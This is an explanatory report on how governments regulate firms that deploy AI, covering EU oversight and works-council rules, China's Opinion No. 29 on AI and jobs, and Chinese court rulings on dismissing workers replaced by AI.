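# Government rules on how firms deploy AI: job guidance, procurement conditions, human oversight mandates and works councils

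## What deployment rules are and how they reach a firm

A deployment rule is a government rule on where, how fast or under what conditions a firm may use artificial intelligence, whoever built the system. Some are statutes backed by fines. Others are clauses in public contracts, legal rights that let employees' representatives delay a new system, or official advice that a firm may ignore. They all concern the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, rather than the developer that builds it.

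An imaginary electricity supplier in an EU country has 200 people answering its phones. It buys a voice agent, a program that talks to callers, can change their accounts and can do most of what the 200 do. Real firms are doing each part of this. In September 2026 the British telecoms company Virgin Media O2 announced a voice agent for some broadband faults, developed with the AI company Sierra. Such calls are a small share of its total, and callers can still reach a human adviser, according to EconoTimes' *Virgin Media O2 Begins Gradual AI Voice Agent Rollout for Broadband Calls* (2026). In July 2026 Centrica, the owner of British Gas, announced 1,300 job cuts in its call centres, saying that its customers preferred AI, according to Al-Ittihad's *شركة تُلغي مئات الوظائف.. وتبرر* (2026).

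Very little stops the supplier from buying the program. A firm in the EU needs no general licence to use AI. If the supplier sells power to ministries or town councils, those contracts may include procurement conditions, which a supplier must meet to win or keep public business, and these may cover AI. If the staff have elected a works council, the supplier may have to bring the plan to it first. A works council has legal rights to information, consultation or, on some matters, a veto.

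Once the program goes live, it processes callers' voices and account details, and it probably logs the staff who take over calls from it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers both kinds of data. If the supplier then wants to dismiss 150 people, employment law applies. An employer that plans collective redundancies in the EU must consult staff representatives and notify a public authority, and national courts decide whether replacing staff with software is a good enough reason to dismiss them.

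The supplier is left with 50 people and a program that decides hundreds of times a day whether a caller gets a refund or a payment plan. The GDPR restricts some decisions that a machine makes alone. If the supplier also buys software that scores how the 50 people handle their calls, it may have duties under the EU AI Act, which classes certain employment-related systems as high-risk and requires human oversight of them.

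The purchase of an AI system is the least regulated stage, although it shapes much of what happens afterwards. By the time a lawyer sees a dismissal letter, the supplier has already signed the contract, fed its call records into the program and reorganised its shifts.

### Developers and deployers

Rules on developers apply at an earlier stage. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. An electricity supplier that only buys a voice agent has no duties under such a law.

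More than two companies are often involved. A vendor such as Sierra stands between the firm that answers the phones and the laboratory that trained the language model. A firm that downloads a model and adapts it to its own call records is part developer and part deployer.

The main reason for a government to aim rules at deployers is that harm depends on how a model is used. The same language model can summarise a fault report, where a mistake wastes a few minutes, or rank 200 employees for dismissal. Testers at the developer's laboratory cannot know which use a customer will choose. Deployers are also easier to reach under national law, since the electricity supplier has premises, a payroll and a bank account in the country, while the developer may be abroad. The developer may also have released an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. A government cannot recall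 those copies by giving the developer an order, but it can still order the supplier to stop using one.

Placing duties on deployers has a drawback. Only a few companies build leading models, while deployers include a large and growing share of all firms, many of them small and unable to examine what they buy. FORSEE's *Digital SMEs’ perspectives on the economic viability of AI* (2026), based on interviews with 20 small and medium-sized digital companies in 12 EU countries, gives an idea of their position. Many relied on large technology providers, which left them exposed to price rises and costly switching and worried about data protection and compliance with EU law. Making such a firm responsible for a system it can neither inspect nor alter may produce little more than paperwork.

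Two labour-law scholars, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), propose in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that employers should stay responsible for software they buy, and vendors should answer for flaws in it. This fits the electricity supplier fairly well, because the supplier chose how many people to keep and when a caller gets a refund, while the vendor chose how the program interprets what an angry caller says.

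### Four ways to act on a deployer

A state can influence a supplier by advising it, attaching conditions to public contracts, imposing legal requirements, or giving the supplier's workers a right to object. The method determines who must act and who can complain if no one does.

Guidance, an official statement of what firms should do that carries no penalty of its own, is the easiest kind of rule to issue. It might ask the supplier to retrain its call handlers before it dismisses any. China's 2026 opinion on AI and jobs is guidance of this kind. Firms don't have to follow guidance, and a dismissed call handler cannot ordinarily sue over guidance alone. It can have more influence on firms that the government owns, funds or licenses, because the government can put pressure on them in other ways. Statements of principle can also lack legal force. The European Commission, for example, says on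 its *Future of Work in Europe* page that algorithmic management (the use of software to hire, schedule, monitor, rate, pay or discipline workers) must be transparent and subject to human oversight. This is only advice for management tools that no EU law covers.

With a procurement condition, the state uses its position as a customer. The supplier is bound by the condition only if it signs the town council's electricity contract. If the supplier breaks the condition, the council can complain, and it can withhold payment or end the contract if the terms allow. A rival bidder may be able to challenge the award. The call handlers usually have no standing because they are not parties to the contract. Procurement conditions do not apply to firms that sell nothing to the state.

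A statute binds every firm within its scope. A recent European example is the Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through delivery or ride-hailing apps. EU countries had until December 2026 to write it into national law. It gives workers rights to be informed about automated systems, to have a person review significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The platform's duty to provide that review is a human oversight mandate, a legal duty to have a person supervise, review or make a decision that AI prepares.

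The supplier's call handlers get none of this, because they do not work through a platform. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that the AI Act does not cover management software that falls outside its definition of AI. They add that the GDPR protects personal data, but an employer can comply with it fully and still impose unreasonable targets and unfair shifts. They want the Quality Jobs Act, which the Commission hoped to adopt in early December 2026, to set the same minimum rights across all sectors and technologies.

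The remaining route is through the firm's own staff, with the state setting a procedure but not the outcome. The firm must inform or consult its works council, and where the council has a right of co-determination, the firm must wait until the council agrees or an arbitration body decides. The council can complain, and it has a large advantage over a government inspector because its members work in the building. But many firms have no council, and a council cannot object to a system it has not heard of. Tea Jarc of the European Trade Union Confederation told Euronews (2025) that in many cases firms introduce new algorithms or performance metrics "without informing trade unions" or the workers. She also said that some systems collect data they should not, such as data on mental health.

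### Protecting jobs and keeping control

These rules mix two aims that come apart easily. One is to protect jobs. The other is to keep human control over decisions.

Suppose an electricity supplier uses software to decide refunds, and a law requires a person to review every refusal. The supplier could comply fully by keeping 50 experienced staff, giving them the power and time to overrule the software, and dismissing the other 150. Customers could then appeal to a person, but most of the staff would lose their jobs. If the law instead forbade dismissing people because software can do their work, the supplier could keep all 200 and have them confirm the software's answers, one every ten seconds. Nobody would lose their job, but no person would really be deciding the refunds.

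Co-op Legal Services in Britain uses AI to score every customer call, and workers described the practice as "oppressive and dystopian", according to bdnews24's report *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026). A law against AI dismissals would not help these workers, who still have their jobs. Aloisi and De Stefano cite a study by Eurofound, the EU's agency for living and working conditions, that associates algorithmic performance monitoring with greater job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. This association does not prove that the software is the cause, since employers may monitor already stressful jobs more heavily.

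The public seems to want both aims served, control over AI and protection of jobs. On control, Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), with fieldwork from spring 2024, found that 77% of Europeans favoured rules that involve workers in the design and adoption of technology, and 74% favoured a ban on fully automated decisions. On jobs, *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* (Goodger and Wierzbicka, 2026) cites a Commission figure that 41% of European workers who use AI are somewhat or very concerned that it will displace them.

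Aggregate employment data do not yet show that AI has displaced workers, according to Goodger and Wierzbicka. Customer service is among the likeliest places to find displacement, but even there the cuts are fairly modest. Gartner surveyed 275 service and support leaders, and the 21% who said they had reduced the number of human agents because of AI had cut an average of 16.7%, according to Gibson's *AI’s effect on customer service headcount* (2026). A European Central Bank paper found that firms adopt AI mainly to improve their processes, with lower staff costs a secondary motive, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026).

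But AI can also reduce employment without dismissals. None of the 20 companies in the FORSEE interviews reported job losses from AI, yet several had delayed or avoided hiring. Dismissal law gives nobody a claim in these cases, because nobody is dismissed. The supplier could therefore shrink its team from 200 to 50 over several years by leaving vacancies unfilled.

Some firms cut jobs for AI too soon and then hire again. The research firm Forrester found that 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI, and expects employers to reverse half of those layoffs quietly, offshore or at lower wages, according to Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) names the payments company Klarna and the carmaker Ford among those taking people back. This rehiring is weak evidence that the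 market corrects its own mistakes without a rule, because a worker who returns on lower pay, or whose job returns in another country, is still harmed by the employer's mistake.

### How many firms these rules concern

A Flash Eurobarometer, an EU opinion poll that the Commission published on 14 October 2026, found that 42% of small and medium-sized enterprises and mid-caps, which are somewhat larger, already used AI or algorithmic management. Another 21% planned to. According to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026), algorithmic management here means digital systems that help managers organise staff or support decisions about tasks, schedules, performance or staffing. The systems need not contain AI, and they may make decisions or only recommend them. The 42% therefore includes both firms with a chatbot on their website and firms with software for planning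 shifts.

Among the firms that used these tools, 47% used them for customer service, 36% to monitor performance and productivity, and 30% for logistics, planning and staff scheduling, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). If 36% of the 42% that used these tools monitor performance, that is about 15% of all the firms surveyed, and some of those may track output without tracking individuals. The subtitle of Aloisi and De Stefano's article places the 42% directly after the 49% of firms that distrust AI for staffing decisions, so a reader could mistake it for the share that make staffing decisions by AI.

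Other surveys give very different adoption rates. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of businesses with at least 10 employees used AI in 2025, up from 8.1% in 2023, according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). An ECB survey of more than 5,000 euro area businesses found that 70% used AI in late 2025, but only 7% used it intensively, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) reports that 30% of EU workers used AI tools, based on a survey by the Commission's research centre. In the euro area, 44% of employed respondents to an ECB survey used AI at least weekly by November 2026, and about 18% used it daily, according to Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026).

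A duty on every firm that "uses AI" could apply to a fifth of businesses or to most of them, depending on how legislators define use. A duty on firms that use software to evaluate their staff would apply to far fewer and would target the harm more directly. Firms also want clarity. In the Flash Eurobarometer, 49% named legal uncertainty as a barrier to using these tools, almost as many as named cost.

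The survey also found that 90% of companies said people take the decisions, and that only 2% of decisions were fully automated. These figures are hard to interpret, because a supervisor who approves the software's shift plan every Friday without reading it counts as a person who takes the decision, and so does one who rewrites half of it. Oversight is meaningful when the person has the authority, skill, information and time to change the outcome and sometimes does so, and nominal when it exists on paper but the software's output always goes through. An employer's survey answer doesn't show which kind of oversight it has. Goodger and Wierzbicka note that the evidence on adoption comes from such self-reports, while AI providers hold the records of actual use. They want the law to require providers to open those records to researchers. The records would show how often people use a system, but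 someone would still have to check how often they overrule it.

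## Government guidance on AI and jobs

China's government can pressure firms that ignore its guidance because it owns many of the largest companies, steers bank lending and decides whether many projects may go ahead. On 23 October 2026 the General Office of the State Council, the administrative office of China's cabinet, published *Opinions on Adapting to the Development of AI Technology and Helping to Build an Employment-Friendly Model of Development*. The document is dated 16 October, and Chinese lawyers cite it by its number, 29.

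The General Office addressed the opinion to provincial governments, ministries and other central agencies, not to firms. Under most of its 18 clauses, officials are to expand existing measures against unemployment, such as funding training courses, improving job-matching websites and adding AI occupations to the national list. Clauses 6, 7 and 13 come closest to regulating how firms use AI.

### Clauses 6, 7 and 13

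Under Clause 6, officials are to promote AI first in jobs where labour is short or conditions are dangerous. In labour-intensive industries they are to be careful about the scope, intensity and pace of its use, and to limit the impact on workers as much as possible. The clause also introduces an "unemployment buffer period", in which a firm that rolls out AI on a large scale would tell the affected workers in advance and help them move to other jobs. The phrase had never appeared in a national policy document before, according to Economic Daily's *AI时代如何平衡创新和就业* (2026).

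The General Office only "encourages" firms to "explore" establishing a buffer period, so a firm that briefly considered one and then dropped the idea would have done everything the General Office asked.

Under Clause 7, reviewers of AI projects in the field of "market access" are to assess the risk to employment if a project may cause a fairly large shock to it. Market access broadly covers the sectors that a firm needs official permission to enter. For all other AI projects, officials are to carry out assessments "in light of actual conditions", which leaves the decision to them. Beijing News (2026), in *国务院部署应对AI替岗，劳动者转型能获得什么政策支持？*, cautions against reading this as a new approval step for every AI project. If the electricity supplier with 200 call handlers were Chinese, it could probably install its voice agent without such a review, because it already runs the call centre and is not asking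 to enter a market.

Clause 13, on workers' rights, is worded more firmly. Officials are to make sure that firms provide the pay, rest and safe conditions the law requires. They are also to regulate AI in personnel management and act against discriminatory hiring, fake job advertisements and breaches of privacy that result from the misuse of algorithms. The clause relies on laws China already had and gives firms no new duties, though it may lead inspectors to examine scheduling software more closely.

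| Clause | Subject | Operative verb | Who acts | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Short-staffed or dangerous jobs | give priority (优先) | Officials | Which jobs count |
| 6 | Labour-intensive industries | handle prudently (稳慎把握) | Officials | Which industries count, and how fast is too fast |
| 6 | Unemployment buffer period | encourage (鼓励) | Firms that wish to | Length, pay, how many workers trigger it |
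| 7 | Projects that need market access | assess (评估) | Project reviewers | The size of a "large" shock, the method, the result of a bad assessment |
| 7 | Other AI projects | assess, as conditions allow (结合实际) | Officials | Whether to assess at all |
| 13 | Pay, rest and safety | urge and supervise (督促) | Officials | Any penalty beyond existing law |
| 13 | AI in personnel management | regulate (规范) | Officials | The rules themselves |

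The wording closest to a requirement in these three clauses is in clause 7, and it applies to the government departments that organise help for displaced workers.

The length of the buffer period is unspecified, which matters because a one-month buffer would add little to existing protections. Chinese labour law already requires 30 days' written notice, or a month's extra pay, when an employer ends a contract on certain grounds, and courts have held that adopting AI is not by itself one of those grounds.

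Beijing News describes two workers whose experiences show that a buffer would also need to include time to look for work and jobs to move into. One, surnamed Guo, translated and checked subtitles for short dramas sold abroad until her employer gave all of the work to AI. She negotiated a month to look for another job while she kept working. The other answered customers' questions for the online retailer JD.com for nearly ten years and now trains the company's customer service AI. The General Office mentions both kinds of help but sets no minimum for either.

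A buffer period also does not help people a firm never hires. Bao Chunlei, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Labour and Social Security, told Beijing News that firms may adjust to AI by freezing recruitment.

### Does the opinion bind anybody?

Opinion No. 29 does not bind firms under current law. Zhang Ying's *人工智能就业风险审查* (2026), a commentary for Internet Law Review, sets out the legal argument. The opinion is an administrative normative document, which ranks below statutes and administrative regulations. It does not define a large employment shock, explain how to measure one or set a penalty. In Zhang's view, its present force lies in its instructions to government agencies, its influence on where public money goes, and the values that courts may take from it.

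Zhang nevertheless expects that within one or two years ministries and local governments will issue detailed, binding rules that turn the employment risk assessment into a compliance step. Zhang therefore advises firms to start keeping records now: a note on affected jobs when each AI project begins, an explanation of how their performance-management software works, and proof that retraining took place.

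The way the idea has developed gives some support to the forecast. In 2024 China's central authorities called on officials to assess job creation and unemployment risk when they approve major policies and projects. In 2025 the State Council applied the idea to AI in one sentence of a longer plan. Clause 7 now specifies which type of project to assess and when. In 2026 Ma Yide, a deputy to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, proposed a formal mechanism for AI employment impact assessments, according to *Two Sessions delegate proposes AI employment impact assessments*. Wei Qijia, a researcher at a government information centre, went further, suggesting regulation of job displacement that brings no corresponding social benefit, as Yicai Global reported in *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*.

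But officials have issued three documents over two years without setting a threshold. Chinese newspapers have also taken care to present the opinion as no obstacle to technology. Shen Wei, an associate professor at Central China Normal University, argues in China Youth Daily's *减缓AI替代冲击 释放就业发展新动能* (2026) that clause 6 does not restrict innovation, but arranges the order in which AI reaches different jobs so that the shocks do not all come at once.

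The forecast is much more plausible for clause 7 than for the buffer period. Officials already run project reviews that firms must pass, and a ministry could add a threshold and a form to these reviews by issuing a notice. A compulsory buffer period would change what employers owe every worker they dismiss, and would presumably need a change to labour law.

Zhang also points out that, even under binding rules, an assessment that relies on what firms declare will miss firms that describe the same cuts as a reorganisation.

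### How officials can move a firm without a penalty

Provincial governments turn national opinions into local policy and sometimes go further. In September 2026, a month before opinion No. 29 appeared, the eastern province of Jiangsu issued 19 measures on employment. According to Beijing News, they included plans to explore a buffer period and a minimum rate of human participation in labour-intensive industries. The province has not published a rate. If it did, this would be the most intrusive deployment rule in China, because factories and call centres would have to leave a minimum share of their work to people. The rule would protect jobs but not necessarily keep people in control of decisions, since workers who merely confirm the software's decisions might count towards the rate.

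Officials can influence firms more directly through project approval. By the end of November 2025, Tiantai, a county in Zhejiang province, had assessed the employment effects of 13 major projects. Each developer first submits its own assessment. The local labour department then examines the number of jobs, their stability, workers' income and their protection, consulting outside experts if necessary. For a project that involved AI data modelling, the department found that the developer would have to recruit specialists from elsewhere, and it began planning local training. Officials put another project, a virtual power plant platform, on hold, partly because it would support too few jobs. The problem in Tiantai was a shortage of new local jobs rather than the loss of existing ones.

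A gentler method is to pay firms that avoid layoffs. China has done this since 2015 by refunding part of their unemployment insurance contributions. Under the 2026 rules, large firms can recover up to 30% of the previous year's contributions and smaller ones up to 60%, according to Xinhua's *支持企业稳岗扩岗 政策“两延续一优化”* (2026). In Jiangxi province, a firm qualifies if it laid off no more than 5.5% of its insured staff in the previous year, with a looser limit for firms of 30 people or fewer, as Fang (2026) reports in *江西延续实施稳岗返还、一次性扩岗补助等政策*. A firm with 1,000 insured workers could therefore lay off 55 and still get the refund. The refund is a fraction of an insurance contribution that is itself a small part of the wage bill, so it gives a firm that can replace a whole department with software little reason to hold back.

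Cheap credit may matter more, especially to small firms. Jiangsu runs a scheme that lends small and medium-sized firms up to 50 million yuan, about $7.4 million, per borrower. Firms with a strong record of keeping staff pay lower interest, according to Ziniu News's *省人社厅发布2026版“苏岗贷”金融产品与就业服务清单* (2026). Similarly, the first clause of Opinion No. 29 opens a special loan programme for stabilising employment to eligible AI companies, though as a reward for creating jobs and not as a condition for using AI.

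State ownership may be the strongest lever governments have over how firms deploy AI. *江苏端出高质量就业“大礼包”* (Huang, 2026) reports that Jiangsu already plans to have state-owned firms recruit a larger proportion of university graduates. A provincial government that can set these firms' hiring priorities could presumably also tell a state-owned telecoms company to slow the rollout of its voice agent, though it is unclear whether any will.

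### The first six weeks

By early December 2026 the opinion was six weeks old, too recent for anyone to measure its effect on employment. Local governments have been active in that time, but it is hard to attribute their actions to the opinion.

On 22 November Jiangsu's government issued its employment plan for 2026–2030. Under the plan, officials are to include employment effects in the "social stability risk assessment", their check on whether a decision could cause unrest. They are also to be cautious about policies that clearly reduce employment, and to build an early-warning system using data on job searches, wages, credit and utilities. This moves employment assessment into an established procedure, much as Zhang predicted. But Jiangsu's government names the national employment plan and the province's own development plan as the basis for these measures, not opinion No. 29.

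In October the freight platform Zhongchu Zhiyun signed a collective contract that covers its dispatch algorithm, freight payments, safety and penalties for drivers. Huang's *江苏多维度筑牢新就业形态劳动者权益保障体系* (2026) reports that Jiangsu's labour department and trade unions guided the process. The contract fits clause 13 well, but the talks almost certainly began before the opinion became public on 23 October, because a platform and its drivers do not negotiate such terms in a week.

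### Adoption targets that pull the other way

Clause 6 is cautious, but a much more forceful policy promotes the use of AI. In August 2025 the State Council issued *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "AI Plus" Initiative* (2025), which sets targets for the spread of AI through the economy. Smart devices, AI agents and similar applications are to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The State Council did not explain how to calculate the rate. It named logistics, commerce, finance and transport among the sectors that should use AI widely, and listed public funds and government procurement among the ways to support this. It also asked for arrangements that tolerate failed trials of AI.

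The owner of a large parcel-sorting centre might want to replace most of the sorters with robots. Under AI Plus, the project would count towards a numerical national target with a deadline. Under clause 6, the local official should handle it "prudently". An official who has to report progress on both policies will find adoption far easier to measure than prudence. China is also some way from its target. At the end of 2025, a little over 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026), although that figure measures firms and may not match the official penetration rate.

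The two documents do not directly contradict each other. The State Council had already said in AI Plus that AI should go to short-staffed and dangerous jobs and that officials should assess employment risks. In opinion No. 29, the General Office repeated both points and, in the first clause, told officials to press on with AI Plus. It added the caution about labour-intensive industries and the buffer period, but gave no figures for either.

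For 2026, China's government set a goal of more than 12 million new urban jobs and an urban unemployment rate of around 5.5%, as Zou (2026) reports in *China to streamline its employment structure*. The five-year employment plan that the State Council released in June 2026 also aims to keep employment in labour-intensive industries stable. According to Zhang, it also provides for ten million subsidised training places a year and for assessing how major policies and projects affect employment. These goals give local governments much more reason to worry about mass layoffs than about any particular job, because the unemployment rate does not change if a dismissed sorter finds work delivering meals.

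### JD.com's promise to 700,000 workers

The best-known Chinese promise about automation came from JD.com, four months before the opinion. The company employs about 700,000 couriers, warehouse workers and sorters. At a business forum on 21 June 2026 its founder, Liu Qiangdong, said that robots would one day make all deliveries and that JD would then need no couriers. He also said that JD had signed agreements with 124 schools to train its blue-collar workers in batches to maintain and repair robots. In May he had told staff that JD would not dismiss any frontline worker replaced by a robot, according to Ruofeng (2026), in *刘强东：将来根本不需要快递员 送70万兄弟去培训*.

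Robots reportedly do 90% of what used to be manual work at JD's Beijing sorting centre, according to Yuan (2026) in *AI时代稳就业要做好两个“加法”*.

The promise would be hard to keep through robot repair jobs alone. JD planned to hire somewhat more than 10,000 robot repair specialists over three years, or about 1.4% of the 700,000 workers, according to Lai (2026), in *当未来机器人送货时，蓝领工人何去何从？*. In August the company announced more than 100,000 repair jobs within five years, as iFeng Tech reported in *京东快递员转型机器人维修 未来5年将创造超10万个相关岗位* (2026). Even if JD filled all of those jobs with its own couriers and warehouse staff, about six in seven would need other work. The 100,000 jobs are also part of a repair network that is meant to span more than 100 countries.

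By August JD had trained a first group of several dozen workers, roughly one ten-thousandth of the number it had announced. They spent some weeks away from their normal duties, and those who passed have started work as repair engineers. Lai noted in July that JD had not disclosed how long the courses would last, how it would assess trainees or what it would pay them during training.

Wang (2026), in *京东70万蓝领的涅槃账本*, doubts that many couriers will move into robot maintenance. Couriers rely on stamina, knowledge of routes and dealing with customers, whereas robot maintenance requires some knowledge of mechanics, electronics or data. Wang knows of no successful precedent on this scale and expects the courses to pick out a minority who can move into technical work. But Wang also thinks that Liu exaggerates the speed of automation. A robot that can handle old apartment blocks without lifts costs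 more than an experienced courier, and probably will for some time. Couriers would keep the awkward deliveries, such as fresh food that customers want to inspect at the door, while machines take over the routes between depots.

If Wang is right about the pace, JD may be able to keep Liu's promise without retraining many people. It could stop replacing couriers who leave. This would honour the promise to current workers, but it would also close off a job that, at JD alone, supports hundreds of thousands of households.

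### Voluntary guidance elsewhere

Outside China, governments have mostly advised firms on how to treat workers when adopting AI and have let firms decide how fast to adopt it. In May 2024, the US Department of Labor published eight principles on AI and worker well-being, which President Biden had requested in an executive order. They included human oversight, openness with workers about the use of AI, and support or retraining for workers whose jobs AI changes. The department added a longer set of best practices that October. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The principles had no basis in statute, so the new administration could drop the policy without Congress's approval.

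Singapore's approach has been more practical. Its *Guide to Job Redesign in the Age of AI*, from 2020, helps employers break a job into tasks and decide which a machine should take over, which a person should do with a machine's help, and which should stay with people. For the electricity supplier, this would mean listing everything its call handlers do before deciding that it needs only 50 of them. Japan's voluntary *AI Guidelines for Business*, which two ministries issued in April 2024, contain separate advice for developers, providers and firms that use AI in their own business.

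None of these documents requires firms to report whether they followed the advice, so it is very hard to tell how many did. An employer that retrains its staff may have done so because of the guidance, because it could not recruit, or because its managers thought it right. Surveys can show what firms did but are poor at separating these reasons, and firms have a strong incentive to give the most flattering one.

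China may produce better evidence, because the General Office's opinion No. 29 orders, in clause 17, a special survey of how AI spreads through firms and which jobs it creates and replaces. If the surveyors also asked displaced workers how much notice they received and where they work now, they could see whether firms had tried the buffer period at all.

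## Dismissal law and layoff notices

A Chinese firm can ignore the buffer period in opinion No. 29, but the Labour Contract Law requires it to have a recognised reason to end a contract against the worker's will. Firms that replace people with AI have mostly relied on Article 40(3). It applies when a "major change in the objective circumstances" behind the contract makes the contract impossible to perform, and the employer has tried and failed to agree new terms with the worker.

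A firm that meets both conditions owes severance of about one month's pay per year of service, on top of the month's notice or extra month's pay. If the dismissal is unlawful, Article 87 doubles the severance. Much of the litigation over AI in China is therefore about whether a worker gets single or double severance.

### Four dismissals

A man surnamed Liu began collecting map data by hand for a technology company in July 2009. Early in 2024 the company automated the work and abolished his department, and that December it dismissed him. Arbitrators, who hear all Chinese labour disputes first, ruled for Liu, and two Beijing courts agreed, according to L&E Global's *Replacing Employees with AI is an Operational Decision, not Force Majeure* (2026).

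The decision depended on the meaning of "objective". Guidelines that Beijing's high court and arbitration commission issued in 2024 define a major change as one that neither side could have foreseen when they signed the contract, typically a natural disaster or a change in the law that forces a factory to move or close. The arbitrators held that buying AI is an ordinary business decision, and that the company was passing the normal risks of new technology on to its employee. The appeal court added that a company operating in a market should expect technology to change. The published accounts don't state the amount of compensation. Under the statutory formula, Liu's fifteen and a half years of service would entitle him to about 31 months' pay after doubling, unless his wage was high enough for the legal cap to apply.

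In the best-known case, from Hangzhou, a quality supervisor surnamed Zhou earned 25,000 yuan a month (about $3,640) checking a language model's answers to users and filtering out illegal content. When the model could do the checking itself, his employer offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan. He refused, and the company dismissed him, citing restructuring and reduced staffing needs. Zhou learned only during arbitration that AI was the reason, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000*.

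In April 2026 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld a ruling in favour of a tech worker who had been laid off and replaced by AI. It held that AI replacement was not a major change, and that a post with a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable alternative. According to Michigan Public's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026), the court noted that the company had not shown that it was shrinking or in difficulty. The ruling therefore does not settle how courts would treat a firm in financial trouble.

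The company offered Zhou 311,695 yuan when it dismissed him, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). The court awarded him 261,695 yuan, as 新闻日日睇 (2026) reported in *杭州某公司以AI为由裁员被判赔26万*. The award was 50,000 yuan less than the offer, perhaps because the company had already paid him part of what it owed. If it had not, Zhou won less after 15 months than he had turned down. The award equals about ten and a half months of his old salary, and more than a year after his dismissal he had still not found comparable work.

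A technology company in Guangzhou introduced an AI drawing system, abolished the post of its graphic designer, surnamed Wei, and paid him about 41,000 yuan in severance and notice pay. Arbitrators at first sided with the company. But it still employed "full-project designers", who take a creative job from start to finish. The company said it had offered Wei such a post orally, but it could not prove this, and Wei said he would have accepted. It also had not trained him to work with the new tools, China Youth Daily reported. A district court awarded him roughly 35,000 yuan more, and the city's intermediate court upheld the award.

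The most recent of the four rulings became public in November 2026 in Yantai, a port city in Shandong province. A company had dismissed a cashier surnamed Kang because of its new finance system. Shuimu's *借口岗位被智能系统替代辞退员工* (2026) says the company judged her unfit for every vacancy before it began talking to her, and then told her it would not pursue a transfer. The company's own trade union objected in writing. The court also found that the company's documents recorded its decision to reorganise but did not prove that the software had made her post unnecessary. Kang won a further 78,000 yuan.

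### What a firm has to prove

Zhang Ying, who expects opinion No. 29 to become binding, derives a test from the Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou rulings. A firm that wants to dismiss someone because of AI should be able to show that the job has, in substance, permanently disappeared, that it exhausted the options for training the worker or transferring them within the firm, and that it made the worker a reasonable offer.

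Wei's employer failed at every step. Zhou's failed most clearly on the offer, and Kang's on the post and the transfer.

Liu's case fits less well. His post and his whole department no longer existed. His employer could not prove that it had discussed new terms with him, and that alone would have lost it the case. But the Beijing panels also held that a firm's own decision to adopt AI cannot count as an objective change. On that reasoning, an employer could pass all three parts of the test and still lose.

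The Guangzhou judge, Chen Shiyuan, was more cautious, telling Southern Metropolis Daily that courts must decide case by case whether AI has replaced a particular job in a particular industry to a degree that the employer could not resist, foresee or reasonably control. A dubbing studio whose customers had all switched to synthetic voices might meet that standard, but an employer that bought a drawing program to save on wages would not. The difference between the two cities matters little while employers keep failing to meet simpler requirements, such as talking to the worker about another job, but it will matter once an employer meets all the others.

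Chinese courts do not formally bind one another, so a court elsewhere could take either line. *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls* (Phoebe Zhang, 2026) reports that the Hangzhou court called its judgment an "exemplary case" that could guide later rulings. Legal experts disagree on whether such guidance is enough. Yin Feiyang, a doctoral researcher whom China Youth Daily cites, thinks the existing clause suits external shocks but fits industrial upgrading badly, and wants the law to impose a duty to resettle displaced workers. Hong Guibin, a labour lawyer in Shanghai, sees no gap in the law and thinks it only needs to be applied to new facts.

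Employers can also lawfully make workers redundant because of new technology. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, points out that Article 41 of the same statute lists "major technological innovation" among the grounds for collective layoffs. An employer can use this ground when it cuts at least 20 people or a tenth of its workforce. It must first try changing contracts, consult the union or the whole staff 30 days ahead, and report its plan to the labour authority. It then pays single severance. A firm may therefore find it legally easier to replace 150 call handlers than one designer.

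### Ten people's work done by three

Zhang Ying's main criticism of the test is that firms seldom abolish a post outright. More often they need fewer people to fill it.

Suppose an insurer in China has 500 employees, ten of whom check claims, and buys a system that lets three people do the same work. Seven redundancies are too few for Article 41 to apply. If the insurer relies on Article 40(3) instead, it should lose, because the post of claims checker still exists. So far the test protects the seven workers fairly well.

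But the insurer doesn't have to rely on Article 40(3). When one checker resigns, it does not fill the vacancy. It lets the first fixed-term contracts of two others expire. Two more accept somewhat more than the ordinary severance and sign a termination by mutual agreement, which Article 36 permits. The insurer then sets new targets based on what the best checkers achieve with the software, and dismisses two for missing them. A year later three people are left, and no court has had reason to ask whether AI replaced the other seven, because judges examine the stated reason for each dismissal and the replacement is visible only in the staffing of the whole team.

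To dismiss someone for poor performance, a Chinese employer must show that the worker could not do the job, train or transfer them, and then show that they still cannot do it. A target that only a colleague using software can reach might be rejected at a hearing. Zhang Ying also lists reorganisation among the labels that shift a court's attention to procedure, but that criticism seems too strong. Zhou's employer cited restructuring and lost. In Guangzhou, the court treated the restructuring as the employer's own choice, like the decision to use AI.

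Expired contracts, unfilled vacancies and paid agreements are the more serious gap. None of them requires the firm to mention software.

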